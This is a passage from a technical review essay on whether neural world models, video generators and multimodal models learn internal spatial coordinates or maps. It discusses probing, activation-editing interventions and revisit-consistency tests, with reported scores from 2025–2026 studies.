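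Forcing poses into standard geometric form lowered the transfer score from 39.4 to 26.4 while slightly raising the probe score. Transfer also fell on the other three datasets, including a large drop on MVImgNet (47.0 to 28.4) and a small one on RE10K (36.8 to 35.7). Mitchel and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and don't establish the cause. But putting poses in a geometric format doesn't guarantee that the numbers have their geometric meanings. A network can use the number labelled "forward shift" to store a fraction of the way between two context images as easily as it can any other number.

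In *IRIS*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that geometric constraints "remain essential" for this kind of learning, though they agree that RayZer's poses can degenerate into codes that work only with its own renderer. Their network places points along each line of sight, projects them into the context images using the inferred poses, and combines the image features there. With a wrong pose, the network therefore retrieves features from the wrong part of the image.

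This is a stronger constraint than a geometric format because it determines how the renderer uses the numbers. It may well improve pose estimates, but XFactor shows that transfer doesn't require it.

In *RayDer*, Prestel, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found another way to get transferable poses without training for transfer directly. They observed that with many context images, latent poses mainly encode time, since knowing where a frame comes in the video is enough to place it between its neighbours. Their network therefore has to draw a view from one image, then two, then three, in random order, because time is a poor substitute for the camera's position when there are few images.

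In their version of the transfer test on DL3DV, 83% of directions were within 20° for both RayDer and XFactor, compared with 32% for RayZer. Within 10°, the figures were 55% for XFactor and 44% for RayDer. RayDer had not been trained on DL3DV.

RayDer also trains on videos with moving people and objects, which creates another possible leak. If a car drives past a still camera, the target image changes, and a network may record that change in the pose if it has nowhere else to put it. Prestel and colleagues added a separate code for such changes. Probe errors and transfer errors fell together in larger models trained on more videos, which Prestel and colleagues take as evidence that the models were learning real geometry instead of better shortcuts. This inference is reasonable for RayDer, but RayZer's results show that it may not hold for other networks.

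Because these poses are relative to a reference image, success at transfer is still no evidence of a code for places.

### Changing the world instead of the network

A different kind of intervention changes the scene while the network is running. *Path Integration and Object-Location Binding Emerge in an Action-Conditioned Predictive Sequence Network* (Ventura, Bosch and colleagues, 2026) trains a recurrent network on scenes of four to six letters scattered over a square. At each step the network receives the current letter and the displacement to the next one, and has to predict the next letter. It receives no images, and the displacements give it a perfect self-motion signal.

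In new scenes, the network's predictions improved as it visited more letters and levelled off within 35 steps. It could have stored every transition separately, such as "from A, two to the right leads to B", but that would take 30 entries for six letters. Storing the letter at each position takes only six.

To distinguish these possibilities, Ventura and colleagues withheld some displacements for the first 100 steps, then tested the network on them. It predicted the correct letter 99.2% of the time. A list of transitions would have no entry for these displacements, though a network could in principle work them out by combining several stored transitions.

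Probes recovered both the letters and their absolute positions. They recovered correct letter-position pairs more accurately than the product of the two separate accuracies would predict. Mismatched pairs, such as the current letter with the next position, had little or no such advantage. This suggests that the network stores a joint code for "this letter is at this position", which Ventura and colleagues call a binding.

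They then replaced one letter after 35 steps. Predictions for the other positions stayed as accurate as before. At the changed position, most of the network's early errors were predictions of the old letter, and these took about 150 more steps to become much rarer. A dictionary of positions and letters could be updated in a single visit. The network learned a letter added at an empty position more easily, reaching its best accuracy on it after about 50 steps.

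These interventions changed the letters in the scene rather than directly editing the network's activations. They show that the memory behaves as if it were organised by position and kept old entries. To show that the network uses the position code the probes found, one would have to edit that code directly, for example by shifting it one unit to the right and checking whether the network predicts the letter at the new position.

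### Editing a position directly

Beckmann and colleagues made such an edit in the Manhattan taxi model, which receives directions instead of images. They changed the activations that encode the taxi's position to indicate an intersection next to the destination. If the model uses this code, its next move should lead from that intersection to the destination. This worked in at least one case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, which is a lenient standard.

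Another test checked whether the model can continue from an edited position. The researchers inserted the code for an intersection, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's code grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. The model therefore uses its position code to compute the next position as well as the next move.

For models trained on images, the evidence is weaker. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied two networks that had learned to predict frames of the Atari games Breakout and Pong from past frames and the player's actions. In one of them, Zhang took the direction ŵ that a probe used to read the ball's position, and changed the activations h to

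h′ = h + αŵ.

As α increased, the network's predictions changed more, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position. Zhang concludes that the network uses these directions, but almost any direction that affects the output would give a similar result. For small changes, Zhang's measure of difference, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is roughly proportional to α², and α and α² have a correlation of 0.97 over evenly spaced values starting at zero.

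Zhang doesn't report edits in random directions, or whether the predicted frame showed the ball in the shifted position. Without these results, the experiment shows that the network is sensitive to the change, but not that the change means "the ball is further right". The ball is also visible on the screen, like the objects in LeWorldModel's tasks.

An edit should have the intended effect and change nothing else. If the network runs forward in time, it should also sustain the altered future, and *Compact but Moving* (2026) notes that an immediate change in output doesn't show that it can. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested for this with a recurrent network that received the numerical positions and velocities of two colliding discs.

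A single edit to the network's 192 hidden units, confined to four directions, could change a disc's velocity. The network then continued the altered motion for 12 steps without further input. The same approach didn't work for position, because the edits failed the tests for unintended changes. Position may therefore be harder than velocity to edit without side effects, even in a network that receives position as a number.

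A network may use its position code even if an edit to that code doesn't change its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that navigated a grid. The researchers replaced its activations with ones from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the model's action in 456 attempts, possibly because other layers held copies of the same information. Replacing them at all layers always changed the action, but this proves little because it replaces so much of the computation that the model is in effect working on the other run.

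### The test for a network trained on images

For a next-image predictor such as the Minecraft network, the equivalent test would work as follows:

1. Collect pairs of latent states from positions one block apart, with the agent facing the same way in both.
2. Average the differences between the latent states to get a vector v for "one block east".
3. At a place that wasn't used to calculate v, add v to the latent state and let the network predict an image.
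4. Compare the prediction with the real view from one block further east, and with the view from the original place.
5. Repeat with vectors for other directions and with random vectors of the same length.

If the network uses v as a coordinate, the predicted image should match the view from the shifted position. The agent's heading, the weather and anything else unrelated to the move should stay the same. A vector for "one block west" should produce the opposite change.

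The Minecraft network's shortcut connections could keep the picture almost unchanged in this test, even if the latent state were a perfect map. One would have to retrain the network without them or edit the features they carry as well. A single vector may also be too simple, because latent distance in that network grew with the logarithm of real distance, and in a ring-shaped code each step points in a different direction. One could instead use a separate vector for each region, or replace the position part of the latent state with one recorded at the target place.

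The strictest intervention test uses places that look alike, such as the two red rooms in the earlier example. Adding a vector that moves the network's coordinates from one room to the other should change the prediction for the next room but leave the current view the same. A vector that only shifts the picture sideways would fail this test.

No published study seems to have run this kind of intervention test on a network trained only to predict the next image of a walk. The closest is the original RUST paper, in which Sajjadi and colleagues calculated the main directions of variation in the network's eight-number latent pose and moved along them. In the images the network produced, the camera rose, circled the scene or moved away from it. The corresponding latent coordinates had a correlation of 0.94 with the camera's true height and 0.94 with its distance from the centre of the scene.

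This intervention changes the image as expected, in a network that never received camera poses. But RUST has a separate slot for the pose, whereas a next-image predictor would have to develop a position code within its general latent state. The demonstration also relies on example images, without measuring whether each one matches the view from the intended position. *ERUPT* (2025) notes that controlling RUST's camera precisely is difficult and may require manual tuning.

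*DreamTour* (2026) describes several methods that also edit latent codes, warping them along a chosen camera path to steer a video generator. These methods take the path and the geometry of the warp from outside the network, so their success wouldn't show that the generator has its own coordinates.

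## What large video models encode about space

The Minecraft predictor trained on walks through a single world, so its weights could store that world's layout. Large video models train on clips of a huge number of places, and researchers test them on places absent from those clips. If such a model has coordinates for a new place, it must compute them from the clip it is processing. It loses them once nothing of that clip remains in its input or memory.

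### Camera poses inside video models

In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for camera poses in the activations of frozen video models. For each video, their probe received the activations for the first frame and three others at least five frames apart. It had to output the depth of every pixel, the 3D position of every visible point and the camera pose of each frame. The positions and poses use a coordinate system with its origin at the first frame.

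The probe is a small transformer with four blocks, which combine information within each frame and across frames. The models Huang and colleagues probed included WAN2.1-14B, a video generator with 14 billion parameters that learned to remove noise from clips, and V-JEPA, which learned to predict hidden parts of videos in latent space. For comparison, they also probed Fast3R, which was trained directly on 3D reconstruction, and DINOv2, an image network that processes each frame separately.

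The pose score, AUC@30, uses every pair of frames. For each pair, one takes the larger of two errors: how far the camera turned, and in which direction it moved. The score works out as 1 minus the average error divided by 30°, where any error above 30° counts as 30°. These are the results on DL3DV, a collection of videos of large, cluttered scenes:

| Model | Training | AUC@30 | Average error, capped at 30° | AUC@30 with a smaller probe |
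|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAN2.1-14B | video generation | 0.660 | 10.2° | 0.567 |
| Fast3R | 3D reconstruction | 0.637 | 10.9° | 0.549 |
| V-JEPA | video without labels | 0.558 | 13.3° | 0.505 |
| DINOv2 | single images | 0.245 | 22.7° | 0.163 |

On DL3DV, the video generator WAN2.1-14B did slightly better than Fast3R, a network built for 3D reconstruction, but Fast3R had not trained on that dataset. On CO3Dv2, which contains videos that circle single objects and was part of Fast3R's training data, Fast3R led by 0.769 to 0.736. Neither model's poses are precise. When the score counts only errors up to 5°, WAN2.1-14B scores 0.136 and Fast3R 0.134 on DL3DV.

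DINOv2 did much better at depth than at pose, and its depth error on DL3DV was lower than V-JEPA's (0.534 against 0.613). A single image contains many clues to distance, but placing four images in one coordinate system requires comparing them. DINOv2 was also very good at matching physical points across two views, so a network can recognise the same point in both views without its activations showing where the point is. Huang and colleagues conclude that exchanging information between frames is critical.

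### What the probe scores leave open

The comparison with DINOv2 doesn't show how much of this comes from training. A video model's activations for one frame also draw on other frames in the clip, including frames the probe never receives. DINOv2's draw on one frame only, so the video models in effect give the probe more images. A video model with random weights would also mix frames, but Huang and colleagues did not test one.

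Differences between the video models are better evidence that training matters, since all of them mix frames. WAN2.1-14B scored 0.660, while CogVideoX, an earlier generator, scored 0.486. Size alone doesn't explain such gaps. The 14-billion-parameter WAN had a 23% lower error for 3D points than the 1.3-billion version, but it had also trained on additional high-quality video. CogVideoX got 2% worse when it went from 2 to 5 billion parameters.

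As with any probe, some of the accuracy comes from the probe's own training, which here used thousands of videos with 3D labels. Halving the probe's width lowered every score by 0.05 to 0.09, though the order stayed the same. Huang and colleagues also trained VGGT, the pose-estimation network described earlier, from scratch on the same videos, and it scored only 0.363. With frozen activations from WAN2.1-14B in place of its image features, it scored 0.686. The generator's activations therefore supply a lot that a network can't learn from this amount of 3D training data.

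The "true" poses are also estimates, which Huang and colleagues produced by running the published VGGT on every frame of each video. The scores therefore measure agreement with VGGT, and any systematic error it makes counts as correct. VGGT builds on DINO features, so any errors it shares with DINOv2 would, if anything, have improved DINOv2's scores.

When WAN2.1-14B processes a clip, each frame can draw on later frames as well as earlier ones, so it isn't a next-image predictor either. The result suggests that training on video can produce activations rich in camera geometry, but it doesn't show that predicting the next image would do the same.

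Even a perfect score would not show that the network has a lasting map, because a network can get relative poses right without encoding places. Each clip also has its own unit of length, since Huang and colleagues rescale every scene. The clips are too short to test a return after a long absence. On CO3Dv2, the probe was trained on activations from the first 76 frames.

### When the camera comes back

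A different kind of evidence comes from video world models, which generate video piece by piece as a user steers them with keyboard actions or a camera path. If the camera turns away from a building and later turns back, the model should draw the same building, but many models draw a different one.

Several systems from 2026 try to fix this with a memory of past views and the camera pose of each view:

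- Nam, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCam*, use poses to look up old views in generated game worlds.
- Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCrafter*, compress old views into a memory that the model queries with the next camera pose.
- Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Compression and Retrieval*, keep a compressed copy of the whole history and let attention, informed by poses, pick out what is relevant.
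- Xia, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *LOCI*, combine stored views with a running summary of fixed size.
- Xu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *GLIMPSE*, store small patches of old views and calculate where each patch should appear in the new one.

Most of these papers report PSNR, which is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared pixel error when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A PSNR of 14 decibels means a typical pixel error of 20% of the full brightness range, and 20 decibels means 10%. The first three tests below compare the generated return view with the generated first view. The last test compares the generated video with a real recording of the same route.

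| Study | Test | Other models | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | 200 frames, out and back | 13.7–16.0 dB | 16.7 dB |
| Yu and colleagues (WorldCrafter) | loops of 528–1,648 frames | 10.4–14.1 dB | 18.0 dB |
| Peng and colleagues | turn away and back | 15.6–20.4 dB | 21.2 dB |
| Xia and colleagues | continue a recording | 11.1–12.5 dB | 14.4 dB |

All eight of the other models in the WorldCrafter test receive the camera path, and several have their own spatial memory. The best of them, Lyra 2.0, stores estimated depth but still reached only 14.1 decibels. In the test by Peng and colleagues, the lowest score came from LingBot-World, a much larger model that attends to its whole recent history. The other two models, which look up old views by fixed rules, scored 19.4 and 20.4.

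The three models that Nam and colleagues compared with WorldCam come closest to a baseline without pose-indexed memory. Yume takes actions as text, and Matrix-Game 2.0 takes them as raw signals. GameCraft converts actions to camera movements but doesn't use poses to find old views. Yume had the highest PSNR of the three, 16.0 decibels, largely because its images were blurred and blurred images differ less. Its sharpness score was 95, compared with 577 for real videos.

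A measure based on DINOv2 features, which depends less on exact pixels, separates the models more clearly. The similarity between first and return views was 0.45 for Yume, 0.60 for GameCraft, 0.62 for Matrix-Game 2.0 and 0.89 for WorldCam. Some of that gap may be due to training data, since only WorldCam had trained on the games in the test.

Revisit scores can also overstate what a model remembers. A model that hardly moved its camera would get a nearly perfect score, because the first and return views would look alike whatever it remembered. A faster version of WorldCrafter scored 20.9 decibels, compared with 18.0 for the full version, although it followed the requested camera path less accurately, with a rotation error of 18.3° instead of 13.5°. A revisit score is therefore weak evidence of memory unless one also checks that the camera followed the requested path.

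### Coordinates outside the network

Pose-indexed memory makes scenes more consistent, but it doesn't show that the network has learned coordinates. WorldCam's version works like this:

1. Convert each keyboard or mouse action into a small rotation and shift of the camera.
2. Add up these movements to get the camera's pose relative to the start.
3. Store each piece of generated video together with its pose.
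4. Before generating the next piece, find the stored pieces with the nearest camera positions, and choose the four whose viewing directions are most similar.
5. Give these to the generator, along with their poses.

Ordinary program code serves as a map in steps 2 and 4. It performs path integration with a perfect self-motion signal and looks up the result in a table. The network only has to generate a view from well-chosen examples.

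Nam and colleagues tested how much the lookup contributes. Choosing old pieces by pose gave a PSNR of 16.42 decibels, against 15.76 for random pieces and 15.18 for the most recent ones. Because the random pieces came with their poses too, the test measures the benefit of choosing the right memories and doesn't isolate the benefit of having poses. The scores are averages over all pairs of matching frames from the way out and the way back. About a sixth of those pairs lie within the 32 frames that WorldCam always keeps as short-term memory, which makes the average less sensitive to long-term memory.

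LOCI shows how easily researchers using a probe can mistake supplied coordinates for learned ones. Xia and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the camera's heading from the model's running summary, and it reached an R² of 0.946 with a median error of 3.6°. But the summary uses camera poses to encode what it stores, and probing an untrained version with the same encoding worked about as well. They attribute the result to the encoding instead of to anything the model learned. In a comparison between two trained models, R² was 0.646 lower for the one without the camera encoding.

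Attention patterns call for the same caution. In a test by Peng and colleagues, the model's attention was strongest for old views close to the requested one, weaker for views that partly overlapped it and weakest for views that faced elsewhere. This pattern may reflect the pose information given to the model rather than a learned sense of place, because the model receives the pose of every view and its attention formula directly uses the relative pose between them.

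### A missing map or a short memory?

A model may fail to redraw a building only because its first view of the building has dropped out of memory, as with a new wall in the revisit tests described earlier. Checking for other causes requires looking at failures that occur while the first view is still available.

LOCI provides the best-controlled evidence. Xia and colleagues trained LOCI and a standard attention model starting from the same video generator, on the same data and for the same number of steps. Both models receive camera poses. They either keep every frame or keep only the first frame, up to 20 older frames with varied views, and the 8 most recent frames.

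On 50 recordings, LOCI scored 13.0 decibels with the limited history and 14.4 with its full history, so lost history accounts for some of the error. But 14.4 decibels still means a typical pixel error of about 19%, even when the model has access to everything it received. On another set of recordings, made in a game engine, LOCI did slightly better with the limited history than with the full one, so a longer memory doesn't always help.

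The standard model could also find the relevant parts of its history. In eight recorded clips, only about 0.1% of the stored features showed the same surfaces as the current view, but those features received 10.5% of the standard model's attention to the past and 11.1% of LOCI's. The standard model often still drew the view incorrectly, even though it had located the first view.

That doesn't prove the model lacks a map. A camera a few degrees off target shifts every edge in the picture and lowers PSNR, even if the building is correct. Small errors also build up, because each new piece of video depends on pieces the model generated earlier.

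Tests that change only the memory also give mixed results. Xu and colleagues switched off GLIMPSE's memory but kept the source view and the camera poses. Colour differences at matching points rose from 0.109 to 0.183 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the number of geometrically consistent matches per image pair fell from 6,480 to 4,693. Memory helped, but the model still preserved much of the scene without it.

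In WorldCrafter, how the model processes its history seems to matter as well as how much it receives. When Yu and colleagues replaced the model's memory with four old frames from the same history, PSNR fell from 18.0 to 13.9 decibels. Both versions passed the same amount of data to the generator, but the full version compressed nine old frames into that amount, using an encoder first trained to draw scenes from new viewpoints. The drop could come from losing five frames or from losing what the encoder had learned about geometry.

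GLIMPSE's main test requires the model to combine views. The camera looks left, looks right, returns to its original heading and then backs away, so the final wide view contains things from both sides that no earlier image showed together. With its memory, GLIMPSE had about 5,070 geometrically consistent matches per image pair, compared with 1,830 to 4,370 for the five other systems. A memory that could only replay old frames would do poorly here, so this is closer to a test of layout than a simple return is. However, GLIMPSE calculates where each stored patch belongs from poses and depths estimated by a separate network.

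The revisit results are good evidence that video world models lose track of what they have drawn, but much weaker evidence about whether they represent layout while they still have the images. Removing the poses and keeping the history would test this only if something else specified which view to draw. Peng and colleagues tried a version without viewpoint information, and PSNR fell from 17.8 to 14.4 decibels. But nothing else specified the view, so the model couldn't have drawn the right one even with a perfect memory.

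### Consistency from images and actions

A model can take actions such as "turn left" as instructions instead of poses, because it can determine which view to draw if it keeps track of its movements. A network can learn to add up actions to get a position, as the recurrent network of Ventura and colleagues did with letters on a square. Nam and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that models with raw actions cannot ensure consistency because a raw action doesn't specify where the camera is and so can't be used to look up old views.

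Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, may be a large-scale counter-example. It generates each frame from earlier frames and the user's actions, without an explicit 3D model. According to the company, its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and its visual memory reaches back about one minute. If so, a model can return to a place without an external table of poses. However, the model could be attending to a minute of stored frames instead of using a map, and the announcement gave no revisit scores that would help distinguish the two.

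None of the five papers fills this gap. Nam and colleagues list Genie as lacking 3D consistency, but they mean the original 2024 model. WorldCrafter's tests use some starting images from Project Genie, a newer Google system, but don't measure its consistency. Xu and colleagues cite another possible counter-example, Infinite-World, a 2026 system whose memory uses no poses and extends to 1,000 frames. None of the five comparisons includes it.

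WorldCrafter includes a variant whose generator reads the memory without specifying the pose of the view it is about to draw. This variant scored 16.5 decibels, below the full system's 18.0 but above all eight other models. However, the memory's encoder still receives the poses of the old views, so the variant doesn't work from images and actions alone.

### Maps that models write down

One can test models that handle both language and images more directly, by asking them for a map. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed such models in three connected rooms with twelve objects. At each of up to 20 steps, a model could turn, look around or go to a visible object. After each step, it wrote the coordinates and facing direction of every object it had seen so far, in a coordinate system centred on its starting point.

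Each layout came in two versions. In one, the model received images. In the other, it received short descriptions of direction and distance, such as a chair that is near and to the front left. The two strongest models in the study were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Their scores, in per cent, were:

| Measure | GPT-5.2: text / images | Gemini 3 Pro: text / images |
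|---|---|---|
| Final map, overall | 80.0 / 32.2 | 81.4 / 52.1 |
| Object positions | 75.1 / 42.0 | 75.5 / 62.5 |
| Objects' facing directions | 91.0 / 20.2 | 92.5 / 32.2 |
| Stability of object positions | 67.6 / 56.4 | 67.7 / 62.0 |
| Model's own position | 86.7 / 64.7 | 85.2 / 73.9 |
| Model's own heading | 98.0 / 93.3 | 99.9 / 98.8 |

Both models made much better maps from text than from images, and some of the image-based maps were poor. The position score is e^(−error/L), where L is the objects' typical distance from the origin, multiplied by the share of objects on the map. Placing all twelve objects at the origin would make the error equal to L, for a score of 36.8%. GPT-5.2 scored only slightly higher from images, at 42.0%, though it may have lost some points by leaving objects off the map. Random guesses would score about 25% on facing direction, which had four possible values.

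The models tracked their heading much better than their position. They could turn only by multiples of 90°, so a model could work out its heading by adding up its turns, without using the images. To update its position after going to an object, it had to judge from an image how far away the object was. The high heading scores are therefore better evidence of an ability to count turns than of an ability to interpret images.

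Stability is the percentage of steps at which an object's position on the map gets no worse. A model that discarded its old estimate and made an equally good new guess at each step would score about 50%, or slightly more because of ties. The image-based scores of 56.4% and 62.0% are not far above that. Zhang and colleagues find that models often record an object correctly and later overwrite it with a wrong position. A short context window probably doesn't explain this, since a model's record of at most 20 steps stays available to it.

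Zhang and colleagues also moved or turned four objects after the first exploration and let the models look again. With images, GPT-5.2 kept the old facing direction for 68.9% of the turned objects and Gemini 3 Pro for 51.1%. With text, the figures were 5.5% and 7.9%. The models had trouble recognising facing directions in images, so they may have kept some of the old directions because they failed to detect the change.

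None of this tests learning from images alone, because the models choose their actions and know what they chose. In a separate test, they received a fixed record of a simple program's exploration, which rules out poor exploration as the cause of their errors. On questions about the layout, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% with images and 90.4% with text, compared with 46.0% and 72.0% when it explored for itself. Three human volunteers did better with images (96.4%) than with text (86.7%).

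A model's written map also differs from its latent state. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models the correct map, accuracy on the questions rose to about 95%, so the format holds enough information to answer most of them. But when the models had to write their own map before answering, accuracy fell slightly, so they seem to have information about the layout that they fail to put on the map. With images, map quality correlated with accuracy at 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro, so differences in the maps account for roughly a third to two-fifths of the variation in accuracy.
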